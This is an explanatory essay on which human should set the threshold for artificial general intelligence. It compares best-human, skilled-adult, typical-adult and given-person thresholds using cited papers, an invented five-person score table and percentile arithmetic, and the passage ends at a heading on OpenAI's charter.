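# Which human should set the threshold for artificial general intelligence

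## What it means to compare a machine with a human

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the breadth and level of ability of a human. Companies that aim to build AGI and forecasters who predict when it will arrive nearly all explain it by this comparison. But people's abilities differ. An adult who proves theorems for a living may get lost in a hospital where someone who never passed a mathematics exam finds his way easily, and some adults will never be able to read a bus timetable. The sentence "this system performs at human level" is therefore neither true nor false until somebody specifies which people the system has to match. The human threshold is the level of human performance that a system must reach to count as AGI, and writers on the subject have set it in very different places.

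*The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats this as a reason to give up the comparison. People vary with schooling, culture, personal history and access to tools, so "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. The paper argues that even a fixed human level would not be general, because humans fail at things that are trivial for machines, such as very large sums. It therefore calls "human-level" "a sociological comparison" and rejects it as a basis for a theoretical definition. That seems right for proving theorems about AGI, but the objection is weaker for other purposes. Growth charts for children are also sociological comparisons, and they work because their makers recorded which children they measured.

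### Where the term came from

The phrase first appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war. Gubrud (1997) worried that automated weapons production would set off an arms race. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do the work in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include organising a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. It did not matter to him whether such a system was conscious. His definition refers to the human brain in general rather than any particular person's, although the jobs he lists require training. He also expected that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because it would not tire, would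 have built-in calculators and databases, and could be copied without first needing a twenty-year education.

Computer scientists later coined the term again, independently. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Someone pointed Goertzel to Gubrud's paper only a few years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the second coinage to 2001 and also describes it as independent. The term "strong AI" already existed, but Goertzel disliked it because its opposite,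 "weak AI", seemed insulting to people who built ordinary systems, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who felt that their field had narrowed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes it in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, took the term as a pejorative that separated colleagues doing meaningful work from the rest.

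"General" clearly meant the opposite of "narrow", but there was no clear way to measure it. Burnell and colleagues quote a definition from the Goertzel and Pennachin book that describes AGI in terms of self-understanding, autonomous self-control and the ability to solve varied problems, including new ones. That definition doesn't mention humans. The version that Legg and Goertzel made popular restored the comparison with humans, defining AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine definitions and found this one ambiguous about "what tasks?" and "which people?". Legg, who named the field, was a co-author of that paper too.

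### Human-level, human-like and human-priced

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes *human-like* intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from *human-level* intelligence, which achieves comparable results. Either can occur without the other. A chess program that wins by searching millions of positions a second plays at human level or above, but no person plays that way. Morris and colleagues recommend defining AGI only by what a system can do, not how it does it, and Burnell and colleagues follow them. A threshold concerns level, so setting one does not require deciding whether a machine's intelligence is human-like.

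Whether a machine counts as human-level can also depend on its cost. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, asks whether a system that reproduces one person's work for ten billion dollars a year is human-level. It is in one common usage, but another also requires the system to be cheap enough to take the person's job. AI Impacts thinks the expensive version matters for how people will react and the cheap one for wages and growth, and it doubts that anyone can say much about the delay between them. In a related example, machines replace every hairdresser in the country by offering haircuts that are slightly worse and far cheaper. On a strict reading these machines are not human-level, even though no human cuts hair any more. If "human-level" instead means making whatever buyers prefer to a human's product, many ordinary machines already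 qualify.

### Five candidates for the human

The most demanding threshold is the best human, which requires a system to equal the top performer on every task it tries. Other writers use skilled adults, meaning people who have the skill a task tests, and Morris and colleagues define their levels by percentiles of this group. A third threshold is the typical adult, someone at or near the middle of the adult population or of its educated part. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the threshold at a well-educated adult. The given-person rule names one person and counts a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds that person in everything he or she can do mentally. The person named could be among the least able adults, who include people with a severe learning disability (the British term for severe intellectual disability), whose reasoning and daily-living skills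 have been very limited since childhood.

A single field, or even a single person, may use more than one of these standards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists definitions in current use among forecasters. Their points of comparison include a "typical human" in each of most professions, "the best human professionals" at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a well-educated adult across the core domains of thought. Legg himself now uses two standards, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He reserves "minimal AGI" for an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole human range, up to producing new scientific theories and symphonies.

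### The four choices inside any comparison

Checking the claim that a system is as good as a human requires choosing a reference population, a level of performance within it, a set of tasks, and a rule for combining the results across tasks.

The reference population is the group of people whose performance sets the threshold. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. They want the sample to cover the full range of human ability, but they also want people whose knowledge has had time and schooling to develop. These aims conflict because the education requirement excludes adults with less schooling. Morris and colleagues let the population change with the task, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Many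 adults know no English, so a mediocre essay may be better than what half of all adults could write but better than what very few literate, fluent adults could write.

A comparison also needs a level within the reference population. This is usually given as a percentile, the share of the population that scores below that level. Someone at the 90th percentile scores higher than 90 per cent of the group. The median is the 50th percentile, with half the group above it and half below. Percentiles show rank but not the size of the gaps between scores. If the best of five people scores 95 in mathematics and the next best scores 40, a system that scores 41 and a system that scores 94 both rank above four people and below one.

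The set of tasks used to compare machines with humans has shrunk over the decades. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Gubrud's 1997 list still included tasks involving mines and aeroplanes. Mitchell explains in Scientific American that the common definitions dropped physical tasks because machines kept struggling with physical objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Each cut makes the threshold easier for a machine to reach, although the human in the comparison stays the same. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, limits the tasks differently, to "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that artistic creativity and emotional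 intelligence may have no well-defined price.

Nobody has a full list of tasks to start from. Morris and colleagues think such a list is impossible, and want a test that people can keep adding to. They also point out that it is harder to show that a system is an AGI than to show that it is not. A critic need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, but its makers would have to show that it passes most of a large and growing collection of tasks, until the remaining failures are too odd for anyone to care about in practice.

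The combination rule turns results on single tasks into one verdict. It may require a system to reach the threshold on every task, on most tasks, or only on average. Morris and colleagues choose "most" and decline to specify a percentage. They expect it to be very high, though probably not 100, because individual humans are also uneven across tasks and everybody still calls them generally intelligent.

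AI Impacts give another reason to hesitate over "every task". By the time a machine's worst skill reaches human level, many of its other skills will be far better than a human's. The first "human-level" system would then look, in their words, "very super-human", and its effects on the world might have begun long before the label applied. They also considered a looser rule, which requires only that a machine be *competitive* with a human, better at some things and worse at others. But a rule that lets strengths offset weaknesses sets no obvious limit on which machines qualify. Firms already pay more for some machines than for an employee, and AI Impacts note that, in that sense, a microscope might be superhuman.

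### Jagged profiles

The combination rule matters because present systems have a jagged profile: they are far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. If a system were equally good at everything, every task would give the same answer and the rule would hardly matter. In *Do we already have AGI?*, a reply to claims that the coding tools Claude Code and GPT-5.3 were already AGI, Todd found AI "superhuman in some cognitive tasks but still worse than almost all humans at others". The economist Gans credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026).

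The unevenness also appears between tasks that look alike. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants an AI system. It substantially improved their performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. Users had no warning when they reached the limits of the system's ability, since a change of wording or format can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Good average performance is therefore a poor predictor of whether the system will answer the next question correctly.

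Hendrycks and colleagues produced a numerical profile of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025. They graded it on ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Its total was 57 out of 100.

Human abilities are uneven too, but less misleadingly so. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, points to what psychologists call the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well in one broad ability to do well in the others. Someone who writes good essays can usually also remember what happened yesterday. An employer who reads the essays can therefore guess at the person's other abilities, and a single average score loses fairly little information. With a machine the guess may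 be badly wrong, so the choice of how to combine scores, which matters little among people, becomes important when a machine is compared with them.

### Five people and one machine

An invented example illustrates this dependence. Five adults and one AI system take four tests, each with a top score of 100. One of the adults, Eve, has a severe learning disability. Hendrycks and colleagues test sense of location as a cognitive ability, under working memory, although finding one's way in a building may look like a physical skill.

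| | Mathematics | Writing | Learning a new game | Finding one's way in a building | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 73.75 |
| Ben | 40 | 95 | 55 | 75 | 66.25 |
| Carla | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 57.5 |
| Dev | 20 | 30 | 50 | 85 | 46.25 |
| Eve | 2 | 3 | 15 | 45 | 16.25 |
| **The system** | 90 | 90 | 58 | 40 | 69.5 |
| Best human score on each task | 95 | 95 | 65 | 85 | 85 |
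| Median human score on each task | 35 | 50 | 55 | 75 | 53.75 |

The row of best scores describes a composite human with Ana's mathematics, Ben's writing, Carla's quickness at games and Dev's sense of direction. None of the five people matches this composite. The system falls short of it in all four areas, scoring 90 against 95 in both mathematics and writing, 58 against 65 in games, and 40 against 85 in sense of direction.

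The system does much better against the medians. It beats them in mathematics (90 against 35), in writing (90 against 50) and, narrowly, in the new game (58 against 55), but falls far short in the building (40 against 75). It therefore passes three of the four tests, which is enough for AGI if the rule is "most tasks" but not if it is "every task".

Read strictly, the given-person rule requires the system to match one particular person on all four tasks, so losing on one task is enough to fail. Ana beats the system on three tasks, and Ben and Carla each beat it on two. Dev and Eve beat it only on the task in the building, where Eve scores 45 and the system scores 40. The system therefore fails to match any of the five people, although it does mathematics better than four of them, one of whom scores 2.

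The system's four scores, however, average 69.5, which is higher than the averages of Ben, Carla, Dev and Eve and lower than only Ana's.

| The system against | Tasks on which it matches or exceeds | Rule: every task | Rule: more than half the tasks | Rule: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite best human | 0 of 4 | fails | fails | fails |
| Ana | 1 of 4 | fails | fails | fails |
| Ben | 2 of 4 | fails | fails | passes |
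| Carla | 2 of 4 | fails | fails | passes |
| Median on each task | 3 of 4 | fails | passes | passes |
| Dev | 3 of 4 | fails | passes | passes |
| Eve | 3 of 4 | fails | passes | passes |

Suppose an improved version scores 50 in the building and the same as before elsewhere. It now passes the strict rule against Eve only. Its average rises to 72, which is still below Ana's, and its score in the building is still below the median.

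The combination rule can change the verdict as much as the choice of person does. Eve and Ana are at opposite ends of the human range, and when results are averaged, the system passes against Eve and fails against Ana. Against Dev, the system passes on the average by more than 23 points but fails under the strict rule. Two people may therefore agree on which human to use and still disagree about whether this system is an AGI, without noticing that they combine the results differently.

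It also helps to apply the rules to the humans. None of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev matches any of the others on all four tasks. Ben, Carla and Dev therefore fail the strict rule against Ana, so it is not very significant if the system fails it too. Failing against Eve would be more significant, because the other four people all match or exceed her on every task.

An ordinary person does not reach the median on every task. In the table, only Ben and Carla reach all four medians. Ana, who has the best average of the five, misses the one in the building. The share of people who reach every median shrinks as tasks are added. If ten abilities were statistically independent, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real share is larger, but it is below half unless the correlation is perfect. Burnell and colleagues write that a system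 above the median on all ten of their faculties matches the capabilities of at least half the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but a system one point above every median in the table (36, 51, 56 and 76) would match only one of the five people, Eve, on all four tasks.

The other choices also change the result. Suppose the sample admits only people who finished secondary school, and Dev and Eve did not. The medians of the remaining three are 40, 70, 60 and 75. The system then fails on the new game as well as in the building, so it no longer passes on "most tasks". Or suppose somebody removes the building task as too physical. The system then passes every median, matches Dev and Eve under the strict rule, and has the highest average, 79.3 against Ana's 75.

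### The same arithmetic on real scores

Fourati applied different combination rules to the published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. His tool is the generalised mean. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and an exponent *p*, it is

((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, in which a strength can fully offset a weakness. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the geometric mean, the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together, replaces the formula. At *p* = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. For GPT-5, Fourati calculates an ordinary average of 58 (Hendrycks and colleagues report 57), a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. For GPT-4, the figures are 27, 0 and 0.

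The score of 16 is somewhat suspect. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a very small constant, and a smaller constant would have produced a lower result. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to changes in very low scores. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 instead of 0 for memory storage. On his figures, the ordinary average would rise from 58 to 61, while the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

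Fourati prefers to average the results over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7. In support, he notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model got roughly 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, since the two scales need not agree. His objection to the plain average is stronger, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede it. They write that a system with a total of 90 per cent but a zero for memory storage would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'", and they advise publishing the whole profile next to the total.

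Even a rule that lets no strength offset a weakness can be applied in two ways. In Fourati's limiting case, only the lowest score counts, whichever task it comes from. The invented system's lowest score is 40, in the building, and Carla's is 35, in mathematics, so the system is ahead of her. The given-person rule compares scores task by task, and the system is behind because Carla scores higher in the building, with 80, and in the new game, with 65.

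## The best human as the threshold

"The best human" can mean one outstanding individual, whom a system must match at everything that person can do. It can also mean whoever is best at each task, so that the system is compared with a different person each time. This composite best human is much harder to match. In the table of five people, a machine with scores of 95, 70, 60 and 70 would match Ana, who has the highest average. It would still be 25 points short of the composite in writing, 5 in the new game and 15 in the building.

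Let *s*(*t*) be the system's score on task *t*, and *h*ᵢ(*t*) the score of person *i*. To match one person *k*, the system needs *s*(*t*) ≥ *h*ₖ(*t*) for every task. To match the composite, it needs *s*(*t*) ≥ maxᵢ *h*ᵢ(*t*) for every task, where maxᵢ is the highest score in the reference population. The composite therefore depends on how many people that population includes. Suppose a sixth person joins the five, and scores 10 on everything except the new game, where he scores 99. The composite's score in the game rises from 65 to 99. Adding people can raise the composite but never lower it. Writers who appeal to historical geniuses expand the population to everyone who has ever lived.

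People can easily demand the composite without meaning to. The phrase "anything a human can do" sounds like a description of one capable person, but people check it one task at a time. A few mathematicians can prove deep theorems, and some people can compose great symphonies, though probably none of those mathematicians can. Each task adds different people to the standard, so the machine ends up having to match all of them at once.

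### Hassabis and the Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and is now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, sets the threshold at the level of the best humans. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that an AGI can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". The system would have to do more than solve hard problems. It would have to invent a theory of physics as Einstein did, create a new genre of art as Picasso or Mozart did, and do this "across all these domains". He would also require it to control a body as well as elite athletes do.

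Kantrowitz objected that many people would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis answered "Of course not", because individual humans have done these things. He reserves "superintelligence" for what no human can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. However, the achievements on his list belong to different people, and no one person has managed them all.

Hassabis gives a better defence in a Dædalus interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). The human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, so he wants a system to match everything that "brain architecture" is known to have done. This makes the reference a design instead of a person, and the same design produced both Einstein and Mozart. The standard is coherent, but it does not quite support his demand for a single system that can do what both men did. The design produced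 them in separate brains, after separate upbringings, so the equivalent for AI would be one design that developers could train into a physicist in one case and a composer in another. Hassabis also grants in the interview that every finite system has to specialise to some degree, and says that the key is the brain's potential to learn almost anything. If so, a test should measure how well a system learns, which a list of masterpieces does only indirectly.

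Hassabis proposes a historical test. In the Dædalus version, developers train a system on knowledge up to 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "For now, the answer is clearly no", he says. He moved the cutoff to 1911 at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026). In his latest version, from October, he asks whether an AI could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what people knew in 1901, as reported in Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), a Brazilian article on a Wall Street Journal profile. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), written a day later, still gives the 1911 version.

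The change of dates alters what the system has to discover. By 1910 Einstein had published special relativity and noticed that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and Hermann Minkowski had turned special relativity into a geometry of four-dimensional spacetime. A system trained on the literature up to 1910 would start with all of that, while one whose training stops at 1901 would have to find special relativity for itself. The 1901 system might still have the easier job, because several physicists besides Einstein were close to special relativity, which needs much simpler mathematics than general relativity.

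Either version tests a single feat, so it cannot establish that a system has "all" human capabilities. The News International quotes Hassabis as saying that success would mean AGI, but a system might derive general relativity and still be unable to find its way around a building. He was more careful in Dædalus, where he wanted several such inventions before a system was even a candidate, followed by an exhaustive search for flaws. Failure is also hard to interpret. Thousands of people could read the physics journals of 1911 and hardly any came close to general relativity, so a fair comparison might allow the machine thousands of attempts.

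Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) had already worked out how to run such a test in *The Einstein Test*. A committee checks the developers' training procedure and then names a past breakthrough. The system trains only on data from before that breakthrough. Historians of science supply the questions that the discoverers were asking, worded so that they do not reveal the answer or even suggest that there is one. A separate team reports the results of any experiment the system requests, if people could have carried it out at the time. The system passes if its ideas are formally equivalent to the original discovery or include it. It may also declare that it has failed.

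Benrimoh and colleagues would accept a breakthrough that took many people years to develop, such as quantum mechanics, so their test can demand more than any individual achieved. But they let the machine read everything available in 1905, an advantage no human could have had. They warn that failing the test would not prove much, because a system that learns from large amounts of text might do badly with the small amount that existed then.

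*The Einstein Test* (2025) proposes a test of whether a machine is a candidate for superintelligence, because passing means matching achievements beyond normal human intelligence. A later version by Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), also titled *The Einstein Test*, is about whether AI can generate transformative science. Hassabis, however, uses nearly the same exam to detect AGI.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives a reason to expect present systems to fail. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that language models have mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and are quickly improving at deduction, but lack a mechanism for abduction (inventing new hypotheses that explain things). His case study is general relativity, which Einstein developed with very little observational data to find patterns in. This is a position paper, and an argument about a missing mechanism is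 weaker evidence than a failed test would be.

Someone who sets a very high threshold for AGI can still expect it soon. Hassabis says he has never changed his definition, but he has shortened his forecast. In January he told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away. By October he expected it in two to three years, according to the Wall Street Journal profile that Mint republished as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

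### Aguirre's scale

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also sets AGI at the level of the composite, but he says so openly. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* he denies that there is a single "human level", but still thinks it useful to name grades of general-purpose AI:

| Grade | What the system can do | Aguirre's examples |
|---|---|---|
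| Human-competitive | Tasks at the average human level, sometimes above it | o1, Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive | Most tasks at the level of a human expert, with limited autonomy | Possibly o3 with added tools, at least in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences |
| Full AGI | Roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, autonomously, with efficient learning | None |
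| Superintelligence | Far more than humans in every domain, including humans working together | None |

The examples are models from 2024 and early 2025. Aguirre's text is stricter than his table, since it puts full AGI at or above "top human expert level". He treats full AGI as synonymous with superhuman general-purpose AI, and says that large groups of top experts have this kind of intelligence but no single human does. He asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of merged into one person, who also speaks 100 languages and works for less than the minimum wage.

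So Hassabis and Aguirre have similar systems in mind but disagree about whether to call them superhuman. Aguirre's usage is clearer. A badly placed top threshold also matters less under his usage, because a system that falls short of full AGI still gets a grade.

### Why set the threshold so high?

The main argument for this threshold is that much of what people hope for or fear from AI is work that few humans can do. Hassabis wants AI to help cure cancer, according to Mint. Most adults cannot design a drug, and a system that merely matched them at everything couldn't either. Aguirre imagines full AGI running diagnosis, treatment and clinical trials at a research hospital as well as its best specialists do, and a crime syndicate using the same system to hack and blackmail thousands of people. If "AGI" meant a system at the level of a typical adult, people could not tell from its arrival whether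 either of these things was now possible.

A high threshold also makes it harder for companies to claim prematurely that they have achieved AGI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had told Kantrowitz that AGI was under-defined and that he wished everyone could agree that we had passed it and were moving towards superintelligence. Hassabis replied that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain".

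The history of the term "AGI" offers mixed support for this threshold. For years people used it in discussions of machines that would transform science or take over the world, which a machine with the abilities of a typical adult would not do alone. But Gubrud's examples were skilled jobs, and Legg and Goertzel asked only for what people can typically do. Neither usage shows a tradition of requiring one machine to match Einstein in physics and Mozart in music.

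The argument from consequences is stronger, but it doesn't justify the composite either. A system that could design a pathogen as well as the best virologist would be dangerous even if it wrote poetry badly. Yampolskiy (2020) himself says in *Human ≠ AGI* that AI does not have to be general to be dangerous, and that superiority in a few strategic domains is enough. Anyone worried about pathogens should track that ability directly rather than wait for a system that is also the best in the world at everything else.

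### A test that every human fails

The obvious objection to the composite is that no human matches it, since Einstein would have failed on music and Mozart on physics. If general intelligence requires matching the composite, then no human has it, even though Hassabis cites the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. One can reply that "AGI" is a label for machines and need not apply to people, but then "general" no longer means what it means when we call humans generally intelligent.

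Critics add that this level is already called superintelligence, which is partly right. Benrimoh and colleagues connect it with superintelligence, and Morris and colleagues reserve their top two levels for the 99th and 100th percentiles of skilled adults. But Hassabis and Aguirre use "superintelligence" for something higher still, and the forecasters at AI Futures have a separate category for AI that dominates experts. Calling the composite "superintelligence" would leave these writers without a word for what comes after it.

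Yampolskiy accepts that humans fail and concludes that they are not general intelligences. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He lists things that machines have learned and that people, he argues, cannot learn efficiently, such as working out a password from the sound of typing or telling from a retinal image whether someone smokes. Where it is unclear whether humans could learn something, he suggests estimating how fast an average person processes information and checking whether 120 years would be long enough to learn it. Under his definition, AGI can learn anything learnable, so it is the same thing as superintelligence, and a human-level system may fall short of it.

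Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from a very demanding definition, under which neither of two agents is general if each can learn something the other can't. The argument shows that human performance at any level is the wrong measure of universal ability. Even the composite best human cannot work out a password from the sound of typing, so this threshold is still too low for Yampolskiy's purposes. But the argument does not show that "general" has to mean universal, and people who call humans generally intelligent would deny that it does.

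Yampolskiy also shows how much depends on the combination rule. He claims that a single agent combining the abilities of 2020's machines would have outperformed any individual person *on average* across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. By that rule, a machine could have passed the best individual in 2020. The claim is hard to test because nobody can list all possible problems or say how much each should count.

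### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, agree in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans are not general, and would give up the term AGI. They argue that evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive what we are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, who is good at chess only by comparison with other humans, since a program that is not particularly hard to write plays far better.

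The composite takes the best human score on every task, but that score may be a poor performance on one task and an excellent one on another, depending on what our ancestors needed. This is a good argument against treating the best human as a natural limit. Machines passed that level in chess long ago, though they may still be far below it in other tasks.

Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They're right about the limits, but Hassabis's threshold concerns only things humans have done, so other possible problems are irrelevant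 to it.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence in place of AGI. Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect specialists to do better than generalists, because a generalist has to divide finite resources among its tasks, so they argue that protein folding and laundry folding should be left to different systems.

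That may be good advice for engineers, but it doesn't rule out a system that matches the composite. A generalist could fold proteins worse than a specialised program and still do it better than any person. The new term also still requires choosing a human. "Exceed humans" at chess could mean beating Carlsen or beating a beginner, and the Carlsen example suggests that Goldfeder and colleagues mean the former. If so, a system must still surpass the composite after it has had time to adapt. The requirement is looser, though, because the system need not have every skill at the same moment. Goldfeder and colleagues do not specify how quickly it must learn or which tasks count as useful.

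### When the weakest skill reaches human level

AI Impacts argues that the first "human-level" machine will already be superhuman at many skills. If so, a high threshold may seem natural, but it may also be unnecessary.

This can be checked with the invented system from the table of five people. Suppose progress halves the distance between each of its scores and 100 every year.

| | Mathematics | Writing | New game | Building |
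|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system today | 90 | 90 | 58 | 40 |
| After about 15 months | 95.8 | 95.8 | 82.5 | 75 |
| After 24 months | 97.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 85 |
| Median human score on each task | 35 | 50 | 55 | 75 |
| Composite best human | 95 | 95 | 65 | 85 |

After about 15 months, the system matches the median on every task. By then it is already better than the best human at three of the four. It matches the composite about nine months later, once its sense of direction has improved enough.

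This helps defenders of the composite answer one objection. They can say that a machine that matches the median on every task will also be unlike any human, so theirs is not the only threshold that leads to a superhuman machine. But it weakens their main argument. They wanted a high threshold so that the word "AGI" would imply rare abilities, but in this example the rare abilities arrive before the system has passed even the median on every task, so the higher threshold only delays the label.

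The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the system is jagged. If it were equally far above or below the median on every task, the first version to match the medians would be quite ordinary, and the composite would mark a real difference. The second is that the system's strong skills keep improving. If its mathematics score had stayed at 90, it would still have passed every median after 15 months, but it would never have matched the composite.

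## Skilled adults as the threshold

An ordinary practitioner, such as a surgeon, translator or programmer of median skill, is a lower threshold than the best human. Morris and colleagues based their levels of AGI on such people in 2023 and revised the framework in September 2025. They grade a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with humans, and on generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. A chess program can therefore reach the highest level of performance and still be narrow.

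| Level | Performance | Examples of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculators, compilers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
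| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system reaches a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and asking for help when needed. The chatbots of 2023 were "Emerging AGI" by this standard. Each level is a minimum, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some tasks.

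Above Emerging, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, as in the example of English writing. Scientific American pointed out that Morris and colleagues do not explain how to find out what the median skilled adult can do. They are also inconsistent about what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high, but in one passage a system needs to pass only "the majority" of a suitable benchmark. A system that passes 60 per cent of the tasks would reach the level only by the second standard.

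### When the average is also the top 1 per cent

Leaving out unskilled people raises the threshold, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let *f* be the share of adults who have a skill, and suppose that everyone else scores lower than all of them. Now take a skilled adult who scores higher than a share *q* of the skilled. She also scores higher than all the unskilled, who make up 1 − *f* of the adult population. The share of all adults who score below her is therefore

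(1 − *f*) + *fq* = 1 − *f*(1 − *q*)

If 2 per cent of adults have the skill, the median skilled adult is at the 99th percentile of all adults (1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99). The 90th percentile of skilled adults is the 99.8th percentile of all adults (1 − 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.998). The table gives the results for other skills, from those everyone has to those one adult in a thousand has.

| Share of adults who have the skill | Competent, as a percentile of all adults | Expert | Exceptional |
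|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| 50% | 75 | 95 | 99.5 |
| 20% | 90 | 98 | 99.8 |
| 2% | 99 | 99.8 | 99.98 |
| 0.1% | 99.95 | 99.99 | 99.999 |

If one person says a system translates Finnish about as well as an average translator, and another says it is in the top 1 per cent of all adults, they may be describing the same score. A system at that level would be rated Exceptional at something every adult can do, but only Competent at a skill that 2 per cent of adults have.

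A system can also outperform nearly all adults and still be rated only Emerging, a level Morris and colleagues describe as "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". If the same 2 per cent of adults are skilled, a system at the 98.5th percentile of all adults beats every unskilled adult and a quarter of the skilled ones. It is still below the skilled median, which it would have to reach to be rated Competent.

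Some people without training outperform some who have it. If 2 per cent of adults are skilled at a task and 5 per cent of the rest beat the median skilled adult, she is at about the 94th percentile of all adults (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.941), instead of the 99th if none of them did.

Deciding who has the skill is harder, and the framework leaves that choice to whoever runs the test. If the best fifth of adults who can program do it for a living, the median professional beats 90 per cent of everyone who can program. A system that writes code as well as this person is Competent if "skilled" means professional, and Expert if it means anyone who can program at all.

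Morris and colleagues don't consistently follow their own rule that a system should be compared with people who have the relevant skill. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than "most people are able to draw", but most people can't draw well. If 2 per cent of adults draw well, a system might draw better than the other 98 per cent and still be worse than every skilled adult.

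### Which humans OpenAI's charter implies

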